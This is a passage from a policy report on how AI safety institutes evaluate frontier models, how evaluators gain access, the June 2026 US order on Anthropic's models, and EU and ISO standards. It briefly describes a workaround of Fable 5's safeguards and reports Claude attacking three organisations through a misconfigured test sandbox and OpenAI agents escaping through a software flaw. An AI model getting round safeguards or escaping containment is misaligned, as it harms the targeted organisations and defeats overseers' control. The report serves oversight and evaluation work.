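If all 23 errors were lenient, the figure would be 69%. The graders were usually too lenient, but for Mandarin both were stricter than the humans, so an institute could not correct for the bias by subtracting the same number for every language.

France tried to improve the grader's instructions. Under the original prompt, the grader had to work out whether a task was malicious, although the organisers already knew this. France removed that question and added one about whether the tools had worked, which would help to separate safe agents from incompetent ones. It tested these changes on only one model, as a proof of concept.

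The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) confirms that the AI Office ran tests in the cybersecurity part of the exercise. The AI Office, the UK and Australia all began with ten attempts at each task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Each then changed different settings to see the effect.

Raising the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choices are, made one model less accurate but hardly affected the other. In the fraud and leakage tests, South Korea tested an agent at eleven temperatures from 0 to 1 and found no significant effect. An institute therefore cannot assume that a setting that has no effect on one model, or in one kind of task, will have no effect in the next.

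Doubling the token limit to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. UK AISI warned that this might not hold for more capable models, and later British work on cyber tasks found higher success rates with larger token limits. A limit that was generous in 2025 could therefore make a newer model look safer than it is. Faulty test environments could do the same. The two models ran into bugs in the simulated computers on 13 to 40% of the tasks they failed. The tasks were still solvable, but better models would probably have got around the bugs more often.

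### What the members have agreed

In February 2026 the Network published eight points of agreement, which are set out in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Evaluators should:

- decide what they want to find out before they design or run a test
- explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work
- choose settings that fit the purpose, whether this is a model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use
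- check the quality of the work, for instance by reading transcripts
- report each evaluation separately
- make the main findings clear to non-specialists
- estimate the uncertainty and make the test resemble real use
- consider different languages and cultures.

Most of these points address problems from the joint exercises, but the Network's reports do not always follow them. Vij and colleagues name both models but not which one scored 85.1%, and the 2025 agent report names neither. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes the aim of improving methods without ranking models. These omissions fit that aim, but they make the results hard for outsiders to check.

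The members left five questions open: whether an evaluation needs a theory of how a capability could cause harm, what to test first when money is short, how much to publish, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test a whole AI system, not just its model.

Some institutes have since proposed answers. France recommends starting from the decision a test will inform, and running a quick test before a deep one. The Canadian institute argues in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), for openness about aims and methods, though it would withhold material that could help someone build a weapon. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) argues that institutes should test applications as well as models, because users meet a model only through an application. Individual members wrote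 these papers, and the Network has not adopted them as common rules.

In July 2026, the Network published its first full guidance document, *Best Practice* (2026), under its new initials, NAAIMES. The document is for outside evaluators who use existing tests with automated scoring. It builds largely on a US draft, and NIST had invited public comments on that draft until March in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

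Its rule on comparability separates how a model produces an answer from how the evaluator scores it. Scoring should always use the same criteria and graders. Prompts and settings may differ between models if the aim is to measure each model's best performance, since a prompt that suits one model may not suit another. Under this rule, the institutes had to fix the pilot's disagreement on GSM8K, because the parsing problem behind it was a scoring fault. The different prompts behind the other disagreement, on SQuAD2.0, were legitimate, provided that each institute reported what it had done.

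If an evaluator keeps tuning the prompts on the same questions that produce the final score, the score will be too high. NAAIMES therefore recommends splitting the questions into three separate sets: a handful for first experiments, 70 to 80% for tuning and 20 to 30% for the final score. These percentages are only a rule of thumb, and a large benchmark needs a smaller share for tuning. On a small benchmark, the split makes the final score much less precise. A test of 200 questions might leave 50 for the score, and for a model that answers 80% correctly, the standard error would then be 5.7 points, compared with 2.8 if all 200 counted.

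The guidance also warns that two companies may serve the same model with different capabilities. One may limit how much text the model can read, or use quantisation, which stores its parameters less precisely to save computing power. To catch this, evaluators should compare early results with the developer's published scores. If they use only the first set of two to five questions, as the guidance suggests, so few answers would reveal only a badly damaged model. The comparison also makes an independent test depend partly on the developer's figures.

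### How comparable the results are

The exercises give good evidence that institutes can find and remove accidental differences when they share code and transcripts, but much less evidence that institutes working separately would reach the same result. The pilot produced the clearest published comparison of separate runs, on school maths. In later exercises, one institute usually ran the tests while others translated the material and reviewed the answers. Japan, Australia and the three teams in the last cybersecurity exercise repeated some of the work, but a full independent repetition of a difficult safety test would be stronger evidence.

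Scores from different exercises are not comparable. Agents passed fewer tests in July 2025 than chatbots had in February, but the models, tasks and definition of a pass had all changed in between. Seah and colleagues nevertheless see the result as a sign that agents may be harder to make safe.

The results have no consequences for the models. In its report on the February 2025 exercise, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes warned readers not to take them as a sign that a model was unsafe or fit for release. Neither the AI Office nor any other member has a duty to act on a poor result. The Network could test the open models in these exercises without a company's cooperation, but it cannot grant the access needed to test an unreleased model.

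The AI Office can still use the methods in its own evaluations. NAAIMES points out in a footnote that the EU's Code of Practice requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity (results hold outside the test) and reproducibility. A provider that follows the guidance would have better evidence of all three.

However, the guidance does not cover several kinds of test that matter most for systemic risk. It leaves out attempts to break a model's safeguards, although Article 55 requires adversarial testing. It also leaves out tests of how a model tends to behave and studies of whether a model makes people better at a dangerous task, and it does not cover agents in detail. UK AISI says the Network plans to work on agents next.

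### What public benchmarks leave out

Even comparable scores would be of limited use to the AI Office if the questions had little to do with the risks in EU law. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) examined this for six benchmarks with 194,955 questions in total. They used a language model to match each question to the 13 capabilities and 9 behavioural tendencies that the Code of Practice names as sources of systemic risk. A question could match more than one.

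On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions tested whether a model makes things up, and 31.2% tested whether it performs reliably. Across all the benchmarks, only 31 questions concerned offensive cyber capabilities, and 17 concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. None concerned evading human oversight, self-replication or automated AI research.

Prandi and colleagues grouped the results by the Code's four main risks. Harmful manipulation appeared well covered, with 88.2% of all questions, while loss of control had 0.4%. The 88.2% figure is misleading because it includes every question about false statements or social bias. Only 642 questions, or 0.3%, tested whether a model can manipulate, persuade or deceive.

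The model that sorted the questions agreed well with human experts on a sample of 597. Its Cohen's kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies. But the sample was too small to reliably test the model on the rarest categories. If only 31 of 194,955 questions concern cyberattacks, a sample of 597 will probably contain none.

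The choice of benchmarks affects the result more. Prandi and colleagues chose from benchmarks that large developers report publicly, added one newer test and left out coding and maths. The six do not include SecureBio, a biology benchmark listed in their own survey and used by OpenAI and Anthropic, or Cybench, which the Network has used twice. The zeros therefore do not mean that nobody tests for these capabilities. The study acknowledges that companies also commission confidential tests.

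The finding shows that a provider could not meet its duties under Article 55 by running these six benchmarks, even if it carefully followed the Network's guidance. The AI Office would need evidence from more specialised tests. Evaluators keep many of these tests partly secret because publishing the questions could help attackers or let developers train their models on the answers.

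## How evaluators and regulators get access to models

An evaluator who wants to test a model for dangerous capabilities often needs access that only the developer can provide. Anyone can download and test an open model, as the Network did in some of its joint exercises, but most of the strongest models run only on the developer's servers. A government that wants to test one of these has to persuade the developer to give access or have the legal power to require it. The UK relies on persuasion, while the EU has had the legal power since August 2026. Both also depend on the US government, which in June 2026 cut off every foreign user of two American models.

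### Kinds of access

An ordinary customer account gives an evaluator the least access, and a place among the developer's staff gives the most.

| Access | What an evaluator can learn | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | How the product answers, and whether its safeguards hold | What the model can do without safeguards |
| Early access before release | The same, while the developer can still fix problems | Changes the developer makes after the test |
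| Version without safeguards | What the model is able to do | How well the safeguards protect the finished product |
| Internal documents | How the company tested the model and why it judged the risk acceptable | Anything the company did not write down |
| Staff on site | How the company builds, tests and uses its models, including those it never sells | Projects and people that the company keeps out of reach |

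Safeguards complicate a test of what a model can do. Suppose an evaluator sets a model 100 hacking tasks. The model refuses 40 of them and completes 30 of the other 60. If refusals count as failures, the score is 30%. If they count as successes, as in OpenAI's test of GPT-6 Astra, the score is:

30 + 40 = 70%

The model's real ability lies somewhere between the two figures, and an attacker who gets around the refusals can use all of it. Testing a version without safeguards removes most of this uncertainty because that version attempts nearly every task. It would also do the most harm if misused, so developers have good reason to limit who can use it.

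Evaluators need the product as customers will get it to test whether its safeguards work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government, the UK institute, private organisations and the company's own teams spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards on its Fable 5 model in the weeks before launch. Anthropic reported that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that works for a wide range of tasks.

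### Access by agreement and access by law

The UK AI Security Institute can test unreleased models because the developers let it. Its director, Henry de Zoete, credited "trusted relationships" with the companies in a letter to a parliamentary committee, quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also works through voluntary agreements. The newsletter article *LLMs on Lockdown* (Jordamøn, 2026) reports that CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, after renegotiating its existing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

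Under such an agreement, a developer can learn of a problem while there is still time to fix it. The institute cannot order the developer to fix it, and the terms it has accepted largely determine what it may publish or share with another government. In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) argues that a review without consequences is not meaningful oversight, and that a system relying on the goodwill of a few executives changes whenever those executives change.

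The AI Office can use the legal powers described earlier to get access without relying on the developer's goodwill. But the disputed exemption for research and testing makes these powers weakest before release, when the UK institute does much of its work. A developer that offers its newest model only to American organisations can also argue that the model is not on the EU market. The AI Office would then have to ask for access, as the UK does.

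The office also needs people who can use the access. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety* reports that Virkkunen, answering a question from a member of the European Parliament in June 2026, said more than 40 of the office's staff worked in its safety unit. Most of them had a technical background, particularly in cybersecurity.

### Mythos and GPT-5.5 Cyber

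In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding security flaws in software that the company did not release it to the public. It gave selected organisations access so they could fix flaws in their systems before attackers found them. The UK institute was among the first bodies outside the US to test the model, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026).

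The Commission had no access to Anthropic's Mythos. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters that by May it had held "four to five meetings" with the company about the model. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that OpenAI had meanwhile offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber on its own initiative. Regnier said a similar offer would be "an ideal outcome" of the talks with Anthropic, but avoided saying whether the Commission had asked for access to Mythos.

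The Commission was also not fully prepared for OpenAI's offer, as it had not decided whether the model should go to the AI Office, the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA or other staff in the Commission's digital department. When journalists asked how the Commission would keep the access from falling into the wrong hands, Regnier promised precautions but did not describe any.

In late May, after lobbying from the EU, Anthropic proposed giving ENISA access to Mythos. The two sides then negotiated for months over the type and extent of the agency's access, but the US government intervened before they could agree.

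### The US order of June 2026

On 12 June, Anthropic received an order to suspend all access by foreign nationals to its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Mythos 5 was the successor to the model that the EU had been asking for, and Fable 5 was a related commercial product with stronger safeguards. The order covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, the company switched both models off for everyone. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

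The government did not publish the order or its reasons. Anthropic understood that officials had learnt of a way to get round Fable 5's safeguards by asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The company said this had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without any workaround. It argued that if this were enough to recall a product, no developer could release a new frontier model. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, and outsiders could not check its account against the government's evidence.

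Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely legal basis for the directive. The law lets the Commerce Department privately inform a company that it needs a licence for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department had often sent such letters to exporters of computer chips, usually about particular customers in China, but a letter covering every foreign national in the world was unprecedented. It was also a sharp change for an administration that had announced in May 2025 the end of its predecessor's export rules for AI models.

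The order made the EU's talks about ENISA's access harder. It also showed that an agreement with a developer gives little assurance of access if the developer's government can override it overnight. In its description of the order, Anthropic mentions no exception for allied governments or safety testers.

### "Trusted partners"

Three days later the leaders of the G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies, met in Evian, France. Some of their delegations discussed the problem with the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, at the opening dinner. These talks produced the idea of giving "trusted partners" access to advanced American models. Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026) cites a diplomatic source as saying the partners could be countries or companies.

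French President Emmanuel Macron argued that nobody would buy American AI if Washington might switch it off at any moment (Stargardter, 2026, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access to Anthropic’s Mythos*). Commission President Ursula von der Leyen pointed out that European and American financial systems are connected, so both sides had an interest in the EU using the best models. By the end of the summit, Macron still expected progress only in the coming weeks.

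The idea would have solved only part of the AI Office's problem, because it was meant to let allies use the models to strengthen their cyber defences. A hospital or power company can do that with a working account and permission to scan its own systems, but a regulator that wants to evaluate the model itself may need a version without safeguards, the developer's test results and answers from the developer's staff.

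In late June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to a letter that Fortune (2026) describes. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the first partners were a small group of American cybersecurity firms. On 30 June, 18 days after the order, the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models. In return Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises.

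Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, but foreign institutions still did not know whether they would get Mythos 5. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power over access a "kill switch". OpenAI had also limited its new model GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the US government's request.

An executive order Trump had signed earlier in June set up a more regular procedure, which is also voluntary. Before trusted partners receive one of a developer's most advanced models, the developer can give US officials access to it for a maximum of 30 days. According to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist*, many were still unsure in September how a company becomes a trusted partner.

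### What the EU and the UK have obtained since

On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA had received access to Mythos 5 and was testing it. AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) adds that the agency already had access to OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra. ENISA received access to Mythos more than three months after Anthropic's first offer, and did not get the newer version that existed by then, Mythos 5.1.

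Regnier credited "constructive engagement with Anthropic" for the result. The Commission had gained its power to demand access five weeks earlier, which may have strengthened its position, but it had not announced a formal demand for Mythos. ENISA is separate from the AI Office and does not supervise model providers. Its tests can help Europe find and fix vulnerable software, but the AI Office would probably need its own evaluation before it could restrict the model.

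The UK's access to new models worsened in the same month. Anthropic did not give the UK institute Mythos 5.1, saying the model was available only to a set of US organisations. Mint, citing Politico, then reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from the institute until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

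A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model, because the developers were American companies. De Zoete wrote that his institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, so if this was the policy, it did not always keep the UK out. British officials played down the request and said the two governments were working closely on the matter.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that Washington had dropped the request. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026) notes that Trump's spokespersons and the two companies did not immediately comment. If the report is right, American developers can again show the UK their models before release. The institute had done nothing to lose its access or win it back, and British law gave it no right to that access.

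### Qualified outside evaluators

A regulator does not have to run every test itself if it can rely on independent specialists to whom developers give access to their models. In November, Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists that the AI Act requires providers of very capable models to have outside experts test them, according to ECO. This goes somewhat further than Article 55 of the Act, which does not mention outside evaluators. The Code of Practice does mention them, so a company that has not signed it can more easily argue that its own tests are enough.

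The AI Office is working out who should qualify as an evaluator. At an online workshop on 15 July 2026, it presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* (2026) describes a two-part system that scores evaluators on their qualifications, such as knowledge of a field like biology and skill in designing tests, and on their independence from the provider's management, money and operations.

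The requirements for expertise and independence can conflict. The evaluators who know frontier models best have often learnt about them by working for the companies that make them, and a small testing firm may earn much of its income from two or three such clients. A strict rule on financial independence could exclude some of the most experienced evaluators, while a loose one would let companies choose evaluators who depend on them financially. The participants asked for clearer criteria on this point. The office has since published its response but describes it as its current view, which may change.

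A shared list of approved evaluators could also help across borders. If the AI Office and the UK institute both trusted the same firm, a developer might need to provide access to its model only once. Neither body has proposed such a list, and each would still have to interpret the results under its own rules.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators usually see a finished model for a short time, while embedded evaluators work inside the company for longer, with access similar to an employee's. In its *Call for participants* of 27 November 2026, the European Commission defines an embedded evaluation as one in which independent evaluators can use the provider's internal models and systems, read its documents and talk to its staff over an extended period. Such access would let them study models that the company uses only internally, like the research model involved in the Hugging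 Face attack.

In a September essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators. Martino Lena notes that the commitment came only days after the company had withheld Mythos 5.1 from the UK institute. She accepts that either decision could reflect good faith, commercial judgement or outside pressure, but argues that safety should not depend on which of these prevails. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match Anthropic's commitment.

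Hungary wants governments to embed evaluators in AI companies. In an informal paper in October, it proposed a Frontier AI Safety Team of EU experts who would join companies during development and testing. Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave* reports that the evaluators would be vetted and security-cleared in advance. They could assess risks and, if necessary, slow or stop the development of a dangerous model. Hungary's technology minister, Zoltán Tanács, said on 1 December that companies' voluntary pledges were not enough and that governments had to take over such initiatives, according to 444's *Tanács Zoltán* (2026).

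The power to stop development makes this proposal much stronger than the companies' pledges, but also harder to carry out. The AI Act does not clearly let officials halt the training of an unreleased model, so the EU would probably have to change the law. In addition, most of the laboratories are in the United States, where EU officials can work only with the consent of the company and the US government. An order like the one of June 2026 would lock out an EU team in San Francisco along with Anthropic's foreign employees.

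In a letter before an EU summit in November, Finland and Estonia called for an independent European capacity to assess the most advanced models, one less dependent on the companies' offices. A team in Brussels would still need access to the models, but a US order could not remove its staff or testing equipment.

The AI Office has not endorsed any of these plans. Its call invites experts to a workshop in January 2027, and the questions it lists show how much is undecided:

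- Should evaluators see training data, internal logs and incident records, and should the company warn them about new training methods?
- Should they stay permanently, for a fixed term or for periodic visits?
- Who should settle a dispute if they want to look at something outside the agreed scope?
- When may a company delay a report or remove parts of it?
- Should a public body such as the AI Office grade the evaluators?

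How useful embedded evaluators are to a foreign regulator will depend largely on the rules on publication. If the company can remove whatever it likes from a report, the report may reveal little more than the company's own safety documents. The call raises a possible compromise in which the report would indicate what the company had removed and whether the removals affected the conclusions. It also mentions rotating evaluators and imposing cooling-off periods. An evaluator who has spent two years beside the same engineers, or hopes to be hired by them, may find it hard to write a damaging report.

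### Reasons for refusing access

Developers and governments have serious reasons for keeping people out. How much weight these reasons deserve depends on the kind of access.

Theft is the greatest danger when a developer hands over a model's weights. A thief can run the model anywhere and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot get the weights back. Giving evaluators an account on the developer's servers is much less risky, because the developer keeps the weights and can close the account, though someone who steals the password could misuse the model until then. Evaluators can do many tests through such an account. For more sensitive work, they can go to the developer's premises or use a sealed test environment like those the Commission is building.

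Outside testers can also make mistakes. According to KultureGeek, Claude's attacks on three organisations began with a wrong setting at Irregular, which was testing the model for Anthropic. The model was supposed to be in a simulated environment but had a real internet connection. This is good evidence for strict technical rules but weaker evidence for keeping tests in-house, since OpenAI's agents escaped through an unknown flaw in OpenAI's internal software.

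Trade secrets are most at risk with embedded evaluators, who may learn about training methods that are valuable to competitors. Secrecy rules and checks for links to competitors reduce this risk, and an evaluator testing whether a model can plan a cyberattack may not need to know how the company trained it. But a company that expects a bad result can also use trade secrecy as an excuse to refuse access, and outsiders cannot tell whether the refusal is justified unless someone independent can examine it.

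The national security argument is the hardest for Europe to answer, because the information behind it is often secret. US officials want to protect American systems before other governments get a model that can find security flaws in them. The CIA's director has compared the most advanced models' capabilities to those of nuclear weapons. Each new foreign user also gives a rival such as China another possible way to gain access.

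Allies reply that withholding the models leaves them exposed to the same attacks. Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* describes the French concern that governments need these tools to protect their energy, water, communications and health networks. Von der Leyen's point about connected financial systems also applies, since an attack on a European bank could spread to American ones.

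The American argument better supports giving US agencies a head start than refusing allies access. If the agencies need time to repair their own systems, they can test a model first and then let allies see it. The executive order gives the government up to 30 days of early access, whereas ENISA waited more than three months for Mythos, partly because of its own negotiations with Anthropic. A longer delay also makes the test less useful, because the developer may have replaced the model by the time the foreign evaluator starts.

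## European and international technical standards

Governments can agree on how companies should manage and test AI without settling who gets access to a model. Technical standards record such agreements, for example on how to keep logs or run a quality department. If two countries use the same standard in their rules, a company can do the work once for both. Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, count this as a form of regulatory interoperability. They also cite a collection of more than 1,400 AI-related standards, but it is harder to find one that is acceptable under both countries' laws.

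### From request to legal effect

Since 1985, EU product laws have set out essential requirements and left the technical details to European standards. The AI Act follows this model for high-risk AI systems. The Commission first requests standards from recognised standards organisations, in this case CEN and CENELEC, two private bodies with members in 34 countries. It sent its first request in 2023, before the EU adopted the Act, and replaced it in 2025. The Commission lists ten subjects for the standards, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity.

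JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, drafts the standards. Experts join through their national standards bodies. CEN and CENELEC open each draft to comments at the enquiry stage, and their members normally hold a formal vote before publication. All members must then adopt the published text unchanged as a national standard. They include members from the UK, Switzerland, Türkiye and four other countries outside the EU, so a standard written for an EU law also becomes a British standard, even though the law does not apply in Britain.

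Publishing a standard does not by itself give it legal effect under the Act. The Commission first checks whether the standard covers the legal requirements. It can hire consultants for this, but for AI it relies on its own staff, according to its February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Under the reviewers' checklist, a standard should, for example, leave no room for arbitrary choices and have reproducible tests. If the Commission is satisfied, it cites the standard in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws.

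Following a standard is voluntary, but once a standard is cited, systems that follow it gain a presumption of conformity with the duties it covers. An annex to each standard shows which articles of the Act its clauses correspond to. For example, if a bank's supplier follows a cited standard on data quality and an authority suspects that its credit-scoring program breaks the Act's rules on data, the authority has to prove the breach. Without the standard, the supplier would have to show that its own method was good enough.

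The European Parliament or a member state can object to a standard after citation. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

The first AI Act standard to complete this process was EN 18286, on quality management systems for providers of high-risk AI. Digital Policy Alert dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its citation to 14 October, more than three years after the Commission's first request. The presumption of conformity has had little practical use so far because the EU has postponed the duties on high-risk systems.

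### How international standards become European ones

The international bodies ISO and IEC run their own AI committee, SC 42. Its members are national standards bodies, including those of the United States and China, and each participating country has one vote. The EU has no vote, though many of its member states do. Experts work on a draft until they reach broad agreement, and then the national bodies vote. A draft international standard passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.

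The Vienna Agreement between CEN and ISO and the Frankfurt Agreement between CENELEC and IEC help Europe avoid duplicating international standards. Under these agreements, one side can lead the drafting while both vote in parallel, or the European body can adopt a finished international standard. The Commission must still assess and cite the resulting standard before compliance with it gives a presumption of conformity.

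A standard's name shows where it comes from. A draft on AI system logging is labelled "prEN ISO/IEC 24970" because the European and international bodies share it. Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, contrasts this draft with EN 18286, which he calls "home-grown".

The Commission says it prefers international standards where they fit the Act. So far, however, they have mostly supplemented European ones. Nannini and colleagues list seven main drafts for the high-risk rules, all of which JTC 21 wrote as European texts. The international texts on their list help with narrower tasks, such as logging or measuring how well a language-processing program works.

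### Two meanings of risk

The main obstacle is that ISO and the AI Act define risk differently. ISO 31000, ISO's general guide to risk management, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. These are the objectives of the organisation using the guide, and the effect can be positive, such as higher sales than expected. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm. Its rules for high-risk systems concern harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

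ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, describes an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and regular reviews with which an organisation controls its AI work. Companies can hire an auditor to certify that they meet it. The European Commission examined whether the standard could serve for Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had found "foundational differences" in the concept of risk and in the purpose of the two systems. It ruled the standard unsuitable, and JTC 21 wrote EN 18286 instead.

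The draft European standard on risk management makes the same distinction. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) describes the text as "not intended for managing risk faced by organizations".

ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to assess how an AI system may affect individuals and society. But the company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, and it can weigh those effects against its business aims.

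### A certified company that falls short

Imagine a firm that sells a program for ranking job applicants and has a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001. Employers use the program on 40,000 applicants a year, of whom 2,000 have taken a break from work to look after a child. The firm's tests show that the program wrongly rejects 10% of this group because of the gap in their CVs:

0.10 × 2,000 = 200 people a year

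The firm wants to grow and to avoid legal costs. Its lawyers estimate a 2% chance each year of losing a lawsuit over the fault, at a cost of €300,000. The expected loss is:

0.02 × €300,000 = €6,000 a year

Correcting the program would cost €80,000. The firm records the wrongful rejections in its impact assessment, decides the risk is acceptable under its own criteria and plans to review it in a year. A strict auditor might object, but ISO/IEC 42001 sets no limit on wrongful rejections. If the firm has followed its procedures and documented its decision, it may well keep its certificate.

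One in ten of these applicants loses a chance at a job, and since most of them are probably women, this may be sex discrimination. Once the Act's high-risk rules apply, Article 9 will require providers to eliminate or reduce such risks through design as far as is technically feasible. The firm knows how to correct the program, so it will not be allowed to keep the fault just because a lawsuit would be cheaper.

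Even with a corrected program, the firm's documentation would be incomplete. Article 17 requires a strategy for complying with the Act, including the procedure for checking a system before sale. According to a comparison by BSI (2026), the British standards body, neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor the general quality standard ISO 9001 covers this requirement.

The firm's certificate is still useful because the firm can reuse much of its documentation, staff training and internal auditing for EN 18286. This overlap makes the two standards interoperable, but they are far from equivalent.

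A model developer would face a similar problem with Article 55. The systemic risks in that article include harm to the public, so a certificate based on the developer's own objectives would not show that the developer had reduced those risks enough.

### No standard yet for general-purpose models

The Commission's request to CEN and CENELEC covers only high-risk systems, so EN 18286 and the other drafts do not tell a developer how to test a general-purpose model for help with cyberattacks or how to protect its weights from theft. The Act also provides for requests on the duties of model providers (European Union, *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*), but the Commission has delayed doing so. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*, reported that the Commission wanted to try out the Code of Practice first.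 He warned that companies might have no legal certainty until at least 2030.

There are good reasons to wait before writing a standard. Government institutes still disagree about basic questions of evaluation, and a standard that takes three years to write could describe tests for models that nobody uses any more. But without a standard, the companies with the heaviest duties cannot obtain a presumption of conformity.

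The Code was much quicker to produce. It was ready less than a year after the Act entered into force, and the Commission and the AI Board then confirmed that it was adequate, as the Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* notes.

The difference between the Code and a standard would matter most in a dispute, for example, if the AI Office considered a company's tests for biological risks too weak. If the company had followed a cited standard for such tests, the law would presume that it had complied, and the office would have to prove otherwise. If the company had instead followed the Code, it could use that as evidence of compliance, but the law would not presume that it had complied.

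Foreign companies helped shape the Code and many have signed it, but foreign governments had no vote on the text, which is a drawback for cooperation. An SC 42 standard would give their national standards bodies a vote and might be easier for their regulators to accept. But it would take longer, and SC 42's members would have to agree on what counts as an unacceptable risk.

### The American route

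In the United States, private organisations write most technical standards, and a 1995 law requires federal agencies to use them where practical. NIST, the government's measurement and standards agency, contributes research and expertise but does not regulate AI developers.

In 2025 NIST began a pilot project to speed up this work with "zero drafts". It collects ideas from companies, researchers and the public, writes a preliminary text and gives it to a private standards organisation, which runs its usual process and can change the text freely. The first subjects included the documentation of models and datasets, and the testing of AI systems. Following the finished standard is voluntary, and the US has no federal counterpart to the AI Act under which following it could give a presumption of conformity.

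An American zero draft could still end up in European law. The US member of SC 42 could propose it as an international standard, CEN and CENELEC could adopt the result, and the Commission could cite it. Other countries could amend the text on the way. A standard for documenting training data would probably fare better in this process than one on acceptable risk, because a list of data sources is useful under either definition of risk.

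| Document | Who writes it | Effect under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standard, such as EN 18286 | JTC 21 | Presumption of conformity after citation, for the duties it covers |
| International standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001 | SC 42 | Possible evidence, but no presumption unless Europe adopts it and the Commission cites it |
| Code of Practice | Independent experts | A recognised way to show compliance, without a presumption |
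| Zero draft | NIST, with public comments | None |

### Who takes part

In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman about how JTC 21 works. It argued that a few large technology companies dominated the committee and that the public could not find out whom the experts worked for.

The second claim is largely correct. According to the European Commission's reply, the committee's online platform shows which national body appointed each expert but not the expert's employer. A code of conduct also tells participants not to reveal who said what, or whom the speaker works for, without consent. Two employees of the same company could therefore sit on the committee for different countries without the public knowing.

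It is harder to establish whether big companies dominate. The Commission has no official statistics, but it pointed to a March 2025 questionnaire in which more than half of the experts were independent or came from civil society, public authorities or universities. The results are on a platform that outsiders cannot use. The "independent" experts could also include consultants with industry clients, and Corporate Europe Observatory wants such consultants to declare their interests. A head count also does not show who has the time to write drafts and attend every meeting.

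The EU pays four organisations to represent other interests in standards work. Small Business Standards receives about €1.65 million a year, the consumer body ANEC €1.37 million, the environmental group ECOS €833,000 and the European Trade Union Confederation €366,000. This money has to cover all their standards work, not only AI. Some of them have real influence in JTC 21. Small Business Standards leads the working group responsible for EN 18286, and ANEC's experts worked on that standard from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. ECOS mostly follows the work without taking an active part.

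Seven Commission officials also attend as observers, five of them from the AI Office unit that supervises the Act's implementation. They explain the law and point out problems, but do not vote or write the drafts.

### Why the standards are late

In February 2025 the Commission reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together. CEN-CENELEC's draft on logging, transparency and human oversight, *prEN 18229-1*, went to enquiry on 28 May 2026, more than 15 months after the date planned in its catalogue entry. The cybersecurity draft was more than eight months late.

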